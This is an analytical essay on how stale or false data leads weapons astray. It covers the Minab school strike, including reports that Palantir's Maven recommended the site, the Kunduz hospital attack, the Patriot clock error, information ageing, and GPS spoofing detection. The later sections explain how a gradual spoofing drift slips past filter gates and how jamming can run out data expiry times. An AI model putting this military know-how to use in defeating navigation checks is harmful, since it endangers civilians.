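Automatic updating would shorten the delay between noticing a change and recording it. But it would help only with observations that reach MARS, so engineers would still have to connect the separate tools. They would also need a rule for conflicting labels. If one source labels a site a naval base and another labels it a school, the program can keep the older label, accept the newer one, or block the site's use as a target until an analyst has reviewed it. The third option is the most cautious, but it could leave thousands of sites awaiting review.

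### The Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. People chose the target, and a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners load into it, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

#### From base to school

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the two sharing a compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Just Security lists other changes from those years: the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school remained next to the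 base, and an Associated Press (AP) reconstruction, reproduced by Airwars, still placed it within the same outer walls.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who later planned the strike. The Decoder credits this finding to the Los Angeles Times, but Bloomberg probably reported it first. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) traces it to a June 2026 Bloomberg article, and The Decoder's account includes a DIA reply to Bloomberg.

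Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated its entry. The New York Times reported that the pictures used were seven years old, which suggests they dated from about 2019. The fence was up by 2016, and a commercial satellite picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If the 2019 date is right, a reasonably sharp picture should have shown all of these, and the reviewers either missed them or didn't compare the picture with an earlier one. The usual explanation for the mistake, that the imagery was old, therefore looks incomplete.

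The New Arab reports that American forces ignored intelligence warnings before the strike, and that analysts had been unable to update all the information they held. A general warning that records are old is little help to a planner with a thousand targets, because it doesn't identify which records are wrong. The 2019 remark was much more useful because it concerned this particular site.

Public information would have been enough. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, Torpey notes.

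#### The strike

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officers at CENTCOM had used the DIA's outdated label to prepare the coordinates for Minab. The missiles arrived between about 10:00 and 10:45 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, with between 170 and 264 pupils present.

Reports differ on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security describes three hits on its compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Bloomberg reports that two missiles hit the school. An early article carried by Newswav used satellite images to count at least six strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appeared to have hit the school. Four months later, an AP article carried by 95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), still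 listed the number of munitions as unknown.

The missile probably hit the building it was aimed at. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, as AP reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A guidance fault and a database fault can cause the same damage. If the mission is right, the guidance worked and the fault was in how people had recorded the site.

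#### The number of dead

The counts differ partly because some cover only children and others include teachers and parents.

| Source | People killed at the school |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | at least 156, mostly children |
| Iranian state media | 168, mostly children |
| UN human rights chief, March 2026 | "a reported 168", including staff |
| Just Security | at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents |
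| Iran's government | more than 170 pupils |
| Torpey | more than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Airwars | more than 100 schoolchildren |

The mission's figure comes from YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). It matches AP's account, in which the mission counted 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in another town. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, gave the March figure in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), and the highest count of pupils is in a report from Iran's Foreign Ministry. The Airwars number is useful because Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group recorded the names and ages of the dead. No complete list exists, so "at least 156" is probably the safest total.

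#### What officials have confirmed

Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Reuters (2026) first reported on 5 March that American investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. On 11 March, according to Space War, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that planners had set the coordinates using outdated data. Two sources told Reuters much the same that day.

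The Pentagon has published no findings from its investigation of the Iran school strike. Senators and other lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (summarised in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the nearly finished report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (recounted in Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). The elections have passed, and the report still has not been released. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible.

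The UN mission's September 2026 report is the main official finding so far, though the US State Department rejected it. The Pentagon had not released its internal review when the report came out, so the report is probably stronger evidence of where the missile was aimed than of how the wrong entry went uncorrected.

### How much did AI contribute?

People began to suspect AI within days, because American forces were using the Maven Smart System to plan the campaign. Palantir, a software company, builds this decision-support system, which grew out of Project Maven and included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

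On 18 March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a different account, given by former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In this account, the base at Minab would have been a deliberate target, one that people select in advance, and had probably been on CENTCOM's list for years. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the list again in the day or two before the strike, and asked for a computer comparison of old and new pictures only if they saw something odd.

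Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can search far more information than people can. The clues were easy to find, and a suitable program could have found them if someone had set it to look for schools. But Maven was in use, and there is no public evidence that it flagged this school.

Six months later, on 18 September, Bloomberg published the account of officials involved in the unreleased review. According to Torpey's summary, they described bad intelligence and outdated imagery, as earlier reports had, but also overreliance on Maven. Planners entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours now took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why.

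Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, these have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was feasible, but that Maven did not yet have it when users were counting on it.

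The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People had written the label "naval base" years earlier and failed to correct it. Maven then seems to have passed the label on with a high priority and made it look current. Just Security had warned in general terms that such a system might do this. The officials criticized the users' trust in the program, which doesn't conflict with the view of the former officials in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the AI systems largely worked as programmed.

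It is much harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. The same wrong entry might have passed a slower process too, as it had passed several earlier reviews. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and CENTCOM's had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Claude's part, if any, is even less certain. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran.

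We can fairly safely infer from Minab that an autonomous weapon that accepted the same database entry would have had the same error in its world model, with no officer to question it. The case doesn't show how often such errors occur, because nobody has published how many other first-day targets were wrong.

### The Kunduz hospital

An accurate record of a protected site doesn't help if it never leaves headquarters. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft with side-mounted guns, attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead. The crew aimed and fired the guns, so this was not an autonomous weapon either. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised an early version of the US Central Command (CENTCOM) investigation in November 2015, and CENTCOM released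 a redacted version in April 2016.

MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the American military, most recently four days before the attack, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, and the crew left without the usual briefing and without loading the list. In flight, an electronic fault stopped the aircraft from sending video or exchanging electronic messages, which made it hard to send the crew the list.

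American special forces on the ground wanted the crew to support Afghan troops, who planned to raid an Afghan intelligence service building that the Taliban had seized. The special forces gave the crew the correct coordinates. But the crew had moved several miles away from their planned circle because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. At that distance the targeting equipment was less accurate, and when the crew entered the coordinates, the sensors pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the building.

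The crew knew that a field couldn't be the target, so they searched nearby for what had been described to them verbally, a large building near a field. The hospital fit that description and was roughly 400 metres from the real target. Campbell said the crew could see no sign of its protected status at night.

When the aircraft later returned to its planned circle, the equipment pointed to the correct building. But the crew had already settled on the hospital, and they trusted the description over the coordinates. They also saw no hostile activity there, which should have been another reason for doubt.

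The crew's headquarters at Bagram airfield had a last chance to use the no-strike list about a minute before the attack, when the crew reported that they were about to fire and gave the coordinates of the building they had chosen. Headquarters had the list and the hospital's position, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched. The crew opened fire at 2:08, and the attack lasted about 29 minutes. MSF reached an American officer at Bagram by telephone at 2:20, but headquarters and the special forces commander did not realize the mistake until 2:37, when the gunship had already stopped firing.

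| | Minab, 2026 | Kunduz, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Official record of the site | wrong: a school listed as part of a base | right: a hospital on the no-strike list |
| Where the correct information was | a separate intelligence tool, and public maps | the list at headquarters |
| Coordinates given for the attack | led to the school | led to the right building, but the sensors pointed to a field |
| How the attackers came to choose the building | from the database | from a spoken description |
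| Would a newer record have helped? | yes | no |
| Would loading the no-strike list have helped? | only if the school was on it | very probably |

An autonomous weapon could make some of the same errors that were made at Kunduz. If its navigation drifts and it finds nothing at the stored position, a weapon programmed to search for the nearest object matching a profile will do roughly what the crew did. A cautious designer would program the weapon to treat an empty field at the target's coordinates as evidence of a navigation fault and break off the attack. The comparison has limits, since the crew could have asked more questions, and a computer that gave more weight to coordinates might have switched to the right building once the aircraft returned to its circle.

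### What would have prevented these strikes?

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed that software automatically compare target databases with public services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person. This would probably have worked at Minab, because the school was on the map.

The check seems to require little work compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 10 are really civilian sites. If the check catches 70% of those 10 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 990, it produces about 37 flags, 7 of them correct. At ten minutes per flag, an analyst could review them all in about six hours, so CENTCOM's one remaining specialist could have done it before the war. These rates are invented, and real ones could be worse in places where maps are poor. But the list for the opening day of a planned war exists well before the first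 launch, so there is time to run the check.

The other 3 civilian sites would still go unflagged. Public maps are most likely to miss the places that may most need protection, such as a clinic that doctors opened last week in somebody's house. Military bases also contain real schools, mosques and clinics, so a flag often won't show whether a particular building is civilian. Anyone can try to add a false school to a public map, which is a good reason for the software to hold a flagged target for review instead of deleting it.

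The choice of default matters more for an autonomous weapon, because there may be nobody to review a flag after launch. In the example above, a weapon that held fire at every flagged site would spare 7 of the 10 civilian sites and about 30 of the 990 real targets. That seems reasonable for most attacks on fixed buildings, which can usually wait a day, but the choice is harder if one of the 30 targets is about to launch a missile.

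Linking the databases would also have helped at Minab, if someone had been required to act on the analyst's remark. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Better software can reduce the number of records that need attention, but it can't resolve a conflict between two records if nobody can find out what the building is.

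A more accurate no-strike list would not have saved the hospital in Kunduz, because its entry was already correct. Engineers could program the aircraft's fire-control computer to block firing until someone loads a current list. But crews would want to be able to override this in an emergency, and the gunship had taken off early because of an emergency. A more promising remedy is to have a computer at headquarters compare every reported target position with the list. The comparison takes a fraction of a second and needs only the coordinates, which the Kunduz crew sent even though their other links had failed.

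## How quickly does the model go out of date?

A no-strike list can be correct when planners load it and wrong a week later. The recorded position of a fast missile can be 70 metres out after a tenth of a second. Engineers call the time since the newest observation the age of information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, write it as

age = t − u

where t is the present time and u is the timestamp of the freshest update received. The last reading in track 0417 dates from 14:32:07, so at 14:32:11 its age is 4 seconds. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits the measure to three engineers, Kaul, Yates and Gruteser, in 2012. It grew out of research on safety messages between cars.

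An entry's age runs from the moment of observation and doesn't restart when a report arrives or someone reviews the file. If reviewers check a building against a seven-year-old picture, as they reportedly did with the school in Minab, the entry is still seven years old afterwards. Computers can also misdate an entry by a few seconds. If a report about a jet takes 3 seconds to arrive and the computer stamps it with the arrival time, the record looks new even though the jet, at 250 metres per second, is already 750 metres from its recorded position.

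### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a drone watches several roads and sends vehicle positions to a loitering munition. Four delays add to the age of each position:

| Delay | Cause | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | the camera or radar needs time to collect a reading | 0.5 seconds |
| Processing | the computer has to find the vehicle and match it to a track | 1 second |
| Transmission | the report crosses one or more radio links | 1.5 seconds |
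| Waiting | the drone looks at other roads before it returns to this one | up to 10 seconds |

Each report is 3 seconds old when it arrives and 13 seconds old when the next one replaces it 10 seconds later. The average age of the model's information is 8 seconds, the delivery delay plus half the gap between looks. Halving the processing time would reduce that average by only half a second, while halving the gap would reduce it by 2.5 seconds.

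Uneven gaps make the average worse. If the delivery delay is constant, the formula is

average age = delay + (average of gap²) / (2 × average gap)

If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 seconds, the drone looks at the road as often as before, but the average age of its information rises from 8 to 11.2 seconds. Long gaps count for more in this average because they take up more of the time.

Sending reports more often can also make the data older, as Yates and colleagues explain, because reports start to queue for the radio link. In a standard model, reports arrive at random and the link sends them in order, taking an average of one second each. With one report every ten seconds, the average age of the data is 11 seconds. With one every two seconds, it falls to 3.5 seconds, but with nine every ten seconds, it rises to 10.2. If the sender drops an old report as soon as a newer one is ready,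 the average age at the highest rate falls to 2.1 seconds. The tracker then loses some of the vehicle's earlier positions, but fresher data usually matters more for a weapon about to fire.

### Some entries age faster than others

An age in seconds doesn't show how wrong an entry is likely to be, since that depends on how quickly the object can change.

| Entry | Possible change | Rough useful life |
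|---|---|---|
| Position of an incoming missile | 70 metres in a tenth of a second, at 700 metres per second | a fraction of a second |
| Position of a vehicle | 900 metres in a minute, at 15 metres per second | seconds for aiming, minutes for searching |
| Position of friendly soldiers on foot | 90 metres in a minute, at 1.5 metres per second | minutes |
| Use of a building | a warehouse becomes a clinic | usually years, but sometimes one night |

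The error sometimes levels off. A boat that keeps patrolling the same 2 km stretch of harbour will be within 2 km of its last reported position, however old the report is. Yates and colleagues state more generally that the error levels off as information ages in stable systems but grows exponentially in unstable ones.

The Kalman filter accounts for the ageing of position estimates by widening their uncertainty at each prediction. Designers have to add something similar for entries that change more slowly, such as a building's use. If 1% of the buildings in a target database change use each year, about 6.8% will have changed after seven years without a new observation, or 68 in a list of 1,000. Any single entry is still 93% likely to be right, so a planner checking one record has little reason to doubt it. War probably raises the rate of change, as families move into warehouses and doctors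 into schools.

One record can also contain entries of very different ages. Track 0417 has a position that is 4 seconds old and a list of protected places that is 9 days old, so a single "last updated" time for the whole track would be misleading.

### When a vehicle drives out of view

Suppose a vehicle that can travel at 15 metres per second disappears behind some trees. If nothing blocks its way, after 60 seconds it may be anywhere within 15 × 60 = 900 metres of where it was last seen. That circle has an area of π × 0.9², or about 2.5 square kilometres. After five minutes the radius is 4.5 kilometres and the area is about 64 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so five times the delay means 25 times the ground to search.

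The larger circle also contains more vehicles that the weapon could mistake for the target. The next table assumes ten other vehicles per square kilometre and the classifier from the earlier example, which flags 90% of real targets and 5% of other vehicles.

| Time since last detection | Radius | Other vehicles in the circle | Wrongly flagged, on average | Share of flags that are the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
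| 10 seconds | 150 m | 0.7 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1 minute | 900 m | 25 | 1.3 | 41% |
| 5 minutes | 4.5 km | 636 | 32 | 3% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. The extra time alone changes a flag from strong evidence into almost none.

The circle is a worst case, because the driver may have stayed on the road or parked under the trees. On a single straight road, the vehicle could be anywhere on a 1.8 km stretch after one minute and a 9 km stretch after five, which is much easier to search than the circle. But a weapon that searches only the road will miss a driver who has turned into a field, and may find somebody else's truck instead.

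### Losing the data link

A munition that flies at 50 metres per second takes ten minutes to reach a target vehicle 30 km away. With a working data link, a drone near the vehicle can keep correcting the vehicle's position. If the link fails at launch, the vehicle could be up to 9 km from its last reported position when the munition arrives, somewhere in an area of about 254 square kilometres.

Once the munition arrives, its own camera can supply fresh positions, but not the other information that would have come over the link, such as a friendly unit's advance, a new clinic on the no-strike list, or an order to cancel the attack. The model's record of these things keeps getting older even after the camera has found a vehicle.

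When the link is quiet, headquarters may have nothing new to report, or its messages may not be getting through. Designers can have headquarters send a short "no change" message every few seconds. If several in a row don't arrive, the computer can treat the link as broken and start counting down to an expiry time.

### Expiry times and fresh looks

An expiry time is the greatest age at which a weapon may still use an entry. Designers can calculate it from the tolerable error and the object's speed. In the earlier check for protected places, the target had to be at least 276 metres from the clinic. The vehicle in track 0417 is 640 metres away, 364 metres more than the minimum. At 15 metres per second, it could cover that distance in 24 seconds by driving towards the clinic.

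The age of the vehicle's position at impact matters, so the calculation has to include the weapon's flight time. If the position can be at most 24 seconds old at impact, and a missile takes 15 seconds to arrive and can't correct its aim on the way, the computer has to launch it within 9 seconds of the last detection. A munition whose own camera follows the vehicle until impact can keep that age close to zero.

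Each kind of entry needs its own age limit. A designer might allow 24 seconds for the vehicle's position, two minutes for friendly positions and seven days for the no-strike list. Under those rules, the no-strike list in track 0417 would block the attack because it is nine days old, even though the vehicle's position is fresh.

If an entry in the world model has expired, the weapon can observe the target again before attacking. This works well for checking position and often type, but much less well for checking allegiance or how a building is being used. The new detection can also be matched to the wrong track. If the weapon is tracking a truck and detects a different one, the track's age resets to zero even though it now describes the wrong object.

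If the weapon can't take a fresh look, it must get input from an operator or abort. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) similarly requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, and otherwise to end it or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link to the operator can only end the attack. The directive doesn't set a number of seconds or minutes, which is reasonable given how much the weapons differ. But limiting the duration of an attack doesn't limit the age of the data loaded beforehand, so a munition that attacks within a minute of activation can still be using a target record from years earlier.

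Very short expiry times also make such a weapon easier to stop, because an enemy could jam its link until the data expired. That may be acceptable for an attack on a parked truck, but much less so for an air-defence battery facing an incoming missile.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there had been running for over 100 hours and did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

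The battery's mode, automatic or semi-automatic, made little difference because the computer had lost the Scud before any decision to fire could be made.

A Patriot radar first searches with its whole beam. When it finds an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look, sets a gate around that position, and processes only the echoes inside it. If the next look finds an object in the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud. At Dhahran the computer put the gate in the wrong place, so the next look found nothing. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), the computer classified the first detection as a false alarm, and the operators' screens showed no sign of the missile. The operators were expecting it because a unit further forward had tracked it as it passed.

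#### A third of a second

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. The computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. The binary digits of 0.1 go on forever, like the decimal digits of one third, but the computer had only 24 bits to store them. It cut off the rest, so each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short.

- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
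- Clock error: 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds
- Displacement of the gate: 0.3433 × 2,000 metres per second = 687 metres

GAO doesn't state the speed it used to calculate the 687 metres. Dividing that distance by the timing error gives about 2,000 metres per second, and the other rows of its table give about the same speed. But GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would move the gate by only 575 metres.

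The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Israeli forces, who also used Patriots, had measured a shift equal to 20% of the gate after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours and 250% after 100 hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%.

The table contains misprints. The calculated clock time after 100 hours should be 359,999.6567 seconds. A text copy, GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), also gives the error after eight hours as 0.0025 seconds instead of 0.0275.

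#### Why the errors did not cancel

The slow clock doesn't fully explain the failure. To predict a missile's next position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are a third of a second too early, subtracting one from the other should remove the error. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel describes noticing this and inquiring further.

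Programmers had modified the old software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one change added a more accurate way to convert clock time, but the programmers did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer could therefore subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

Take two pulses exactly one second apart, the first of them 100 hours after start-up:

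| Conversion used | First pulse | Second pulse | Calculated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 seconds |
| Old for the first, new for the second | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 seconds |

If both places had used the old conversion, the time gap would have been wrong by only a millionth of a second. Updating the conversion in only one place therefore did more harm than leaving both alone. The radar readings were fresh, but the computer treated the last one as a third of a second older than it was, so it looked too far along the missile's path.

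Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, identifies two design faults: the poor number format and the use of time since start-up when the task needed only the time between readings. Correcting either would have prevented the miscalculation. Ladkin also describes the interceptor as badly aimed, whereas GAO found that the battery never engaged the Scud, but this disagreement doesn't affect the reasoning about the clock.

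A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when they tracked them. The case is good evidence that a tiny error in a world model can stop a weapon from tracking a real missile, but it is not an example of a weapon attacking the wrong object.

### The correction that arrived a day late

The Army already knew about the problem from the Israeli measurements, which it received on 11 February. It released corrected software five days later, but the software took another ten days to reach Dhahran, arriving on 26 February, the day after the attack.

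Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport during a war. Saǧlam adds that the cassettes left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but did not have the highest delivery priority.

A much simpler remedy was to restart the Patriot, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. An instruction to restart every eight hours would probably have kept the gate close enough to track a Scud. On 21 February, the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that meant. Officials assumed that nobody ran the system long enough to lose a Scud. They also had not used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit, although the calculation is simple.

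The Americans were slow to find the fault partly because they had little data of their own. Patriots had no built-in recorder. US commanders feared that portable recorders would shut the system down, so they did not use them, though Israeli commanders did.

Updating the Patriot's software also had risks, because each installation shut a battery down for at least one to two hours. The Army changed the software six times during the conflict. A commander expecting a Scud attack had to weigh the loss of protection during an installation against leaving in place a fault that might never affect the battery.

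### Retraining and retesting

Unlike the Patriot's clock, a classifier goes out of date when the enemy's equipment no longer looks like the pictures the classifier was trained on, for example because the enemy has welded cages onto its tanks or bought a new launcher. Developers retrained Maven quickly for Ukraine, but a munition in a storage crate keeps its old software until someone installs the new version.

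Retraining for one setting can also make a classifier worse in others, as happened with the weapon adjusted for European trials. Testers therefore need to repeat the old tests as well as add new ones.

Tests for rare but serious errors have to be large. In the earlier base-rate example, the classifier had to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in a thousand. To be 95% confident that it meets that limit, testers would need to show it about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a single wrong flag, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. A computer can quickly repeat the test on a new version using stored pictures, but if that version is meant for a new region, someone has to collect pictures there first.

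Tests also have to last as long as real use. A one-hour trial of the Patriot would have shown a shift of 7 metres, too small to worry anyone. GAO reported that the Army ran an endurance test after the war.

#### American rules

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data. After the first operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate checks to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Automated tools should do these checks whenever feasible. The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more tests.

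An autonomous weapon may need senior officials' approval again, both before formal development and before use, if a new version's algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what they approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Adding pictures of a repainted truck would presumably not count and adding a new class of target might, but many possible updates fall between these two. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate testing requirements.

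These rules may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appeared to be public by early December.

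The Pentagon is also trying to write software faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. Faster coding would shorten only part of the process. Even if programmers had corrected the Patriot's clock in an hour and nobody had spent time testing the fix, delivery took ten days, so the new software would not have reached Dhahran until 21 February.

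Supporters of both faster and slower updates could reasonably cite Dhahran. Soldiers died there while the correction was in transit, but an incomplete wartime modification had helped cause the fault. Much of the disagreement is about whether testing can speed up along with coding. Automated tests make this plausible for known faults, but they help less with conditions nobody has thought to test.

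#### Recent audits

*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports GAO's December 2025 finding that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully reflect four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, using digital twins (computer replicas of a system), and collecting users' feedback throughout. GAO made 13 recommendations. The first, on giving testers a say in early plans, was still open in March 2026, when GAO recorded that the Pentagon agreed with it and planned to revise its policies.

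A second GAO review, published in October 2026, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey can't show how common this is, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage. It also covered tools other than weapons. But this uncertainty about monitoring is worrying for any classifier whose surroundings may change, because developers can't retrain it for a change nobody has reported to them.

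## How can the weapon tell genuine data from false data?

A reading only one second old can still be false, because an enemy may have sent it or staged the scene that the sensor recorded. A computer that adds a report to the world model therefore relies on the report being authentic, meaning that it came from the source it names, nobody altered it on the way, and it matches what is really there.

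Cryptographic signatures can show where a message came from and whether it was altered. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver's computer checks that the code matches both the message and the sender. The check fails if someone changes even one digit of a coordinate, but it doesn't detect mistakes the sender made before signing.

| Invented example | From the claimed source? | Unaltered? | Matches reality? |
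|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly drone films a wooden launcher and reports a real one | yes | yes | no |
| An analyst signs a record that lists a school as a naval base | yes | yes | no |
| An enemy resends a friendly unit's signed position report from yesterday | yes | yes | no longer |
| A villager phones in the location of a new clinic | unknown | unknown | yes |

If a signed message includes the time it was sent, the weapon's computer can reject an old report that is sent again. But a signature doesn't show whether the report is accurate. A properly signed message may report a launcher that is actually a wooden decoy, and a villager's report may be true even though it is unsigned.

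### False satellite signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position and the time from signals sent by several satellites. The signals arrive weak, so an enemy can drown them in noise (jamming) or transmit stronger counterfeits (spoofing). Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, which the computer can detect, but spoofing gives it a wrong position that may look normal. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) explains that airliners' flight computers usually rely on GPS and switch to inertial sensors and radio beacons when GPS is unavailable. A spoofed receiver can still report that GPS is available, so the computer may never switch.

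Spoofing is now common in war. Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in the Russian region of Kaliningrad in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 km. The transmitters reportedly sent Ukrainian strike drones off course into NATO countries, and one drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot. In November, Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported that interference from Kaliningrad was still affecting the drones' flight paths.

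The Ukrainians had launched these drones at refineries and ports that people had chosen, so the case is evidence about navigation, not autonomous target selection. A drone can also drift across a border when jamming blocks all its satellite signals, so a crash site alone doesn't show whether the drone was spoofed or jammed.

Ukraine defends Kyiv in a similar way. Its Lima system makes nearby receivers report a position in Peru. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) republishes an extract in which New York Times reporters watched this happen to the car they were following. RNTF, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, warns that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation about such systems.

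A false position also makes an autonomous weapon's check for protected places unreliable, as any navigation fault does, and a false time can make an old entry in the world model look recent.

### Checking a position against the prediction

Inertial sensors measure the weapon's acceleration and rotation, which counterfeit satellite signals can't change. The computer adds up these measurements to estimate how far the weapon has moved, but small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t², which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Inertial sensors are therefore a good check on satellite positions only over short periods.

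The computer can test each satellite position reading with a gate, as a tracker does with new detections. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 4 metres and the satellite reading has one of 3 metres, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5 metres. A gate of three standard deviations accepts differences of up to 15 metres, so the computer rejects a reading that suddenly jumps by 500 metres.

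A gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose the false position moves away from the true one by 1 metre every second. The Kalman filter corrects its prediction by 16/25, or 64%, of the difference between the prediction and each reading, so its estimate follows the false position. The difference settles at 1/0.64, or about 1.6 metres, which is far inside the gate, so the filter accepts every reading. After ten minutes the estimate is about 600 metres off.

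*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives a general limit of this kind. The difference that the test measures can't exceed a bound set by the navigation computer's own error and the size of the disturbance, so a small disturbance may produce a difference too small to detect.

One remedy is to add up the differences over time, a method that *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* (2025) also describes. Errors in genuine data fall on both sides of zero and mostly cancel. Over 100 readings, their average should have a standard deviation of 5/√100 = 0.5 metres, so a steady difference of 1.6 metres stands out. But at one reading per second, the weapon's position is already about 100 metres off by then.

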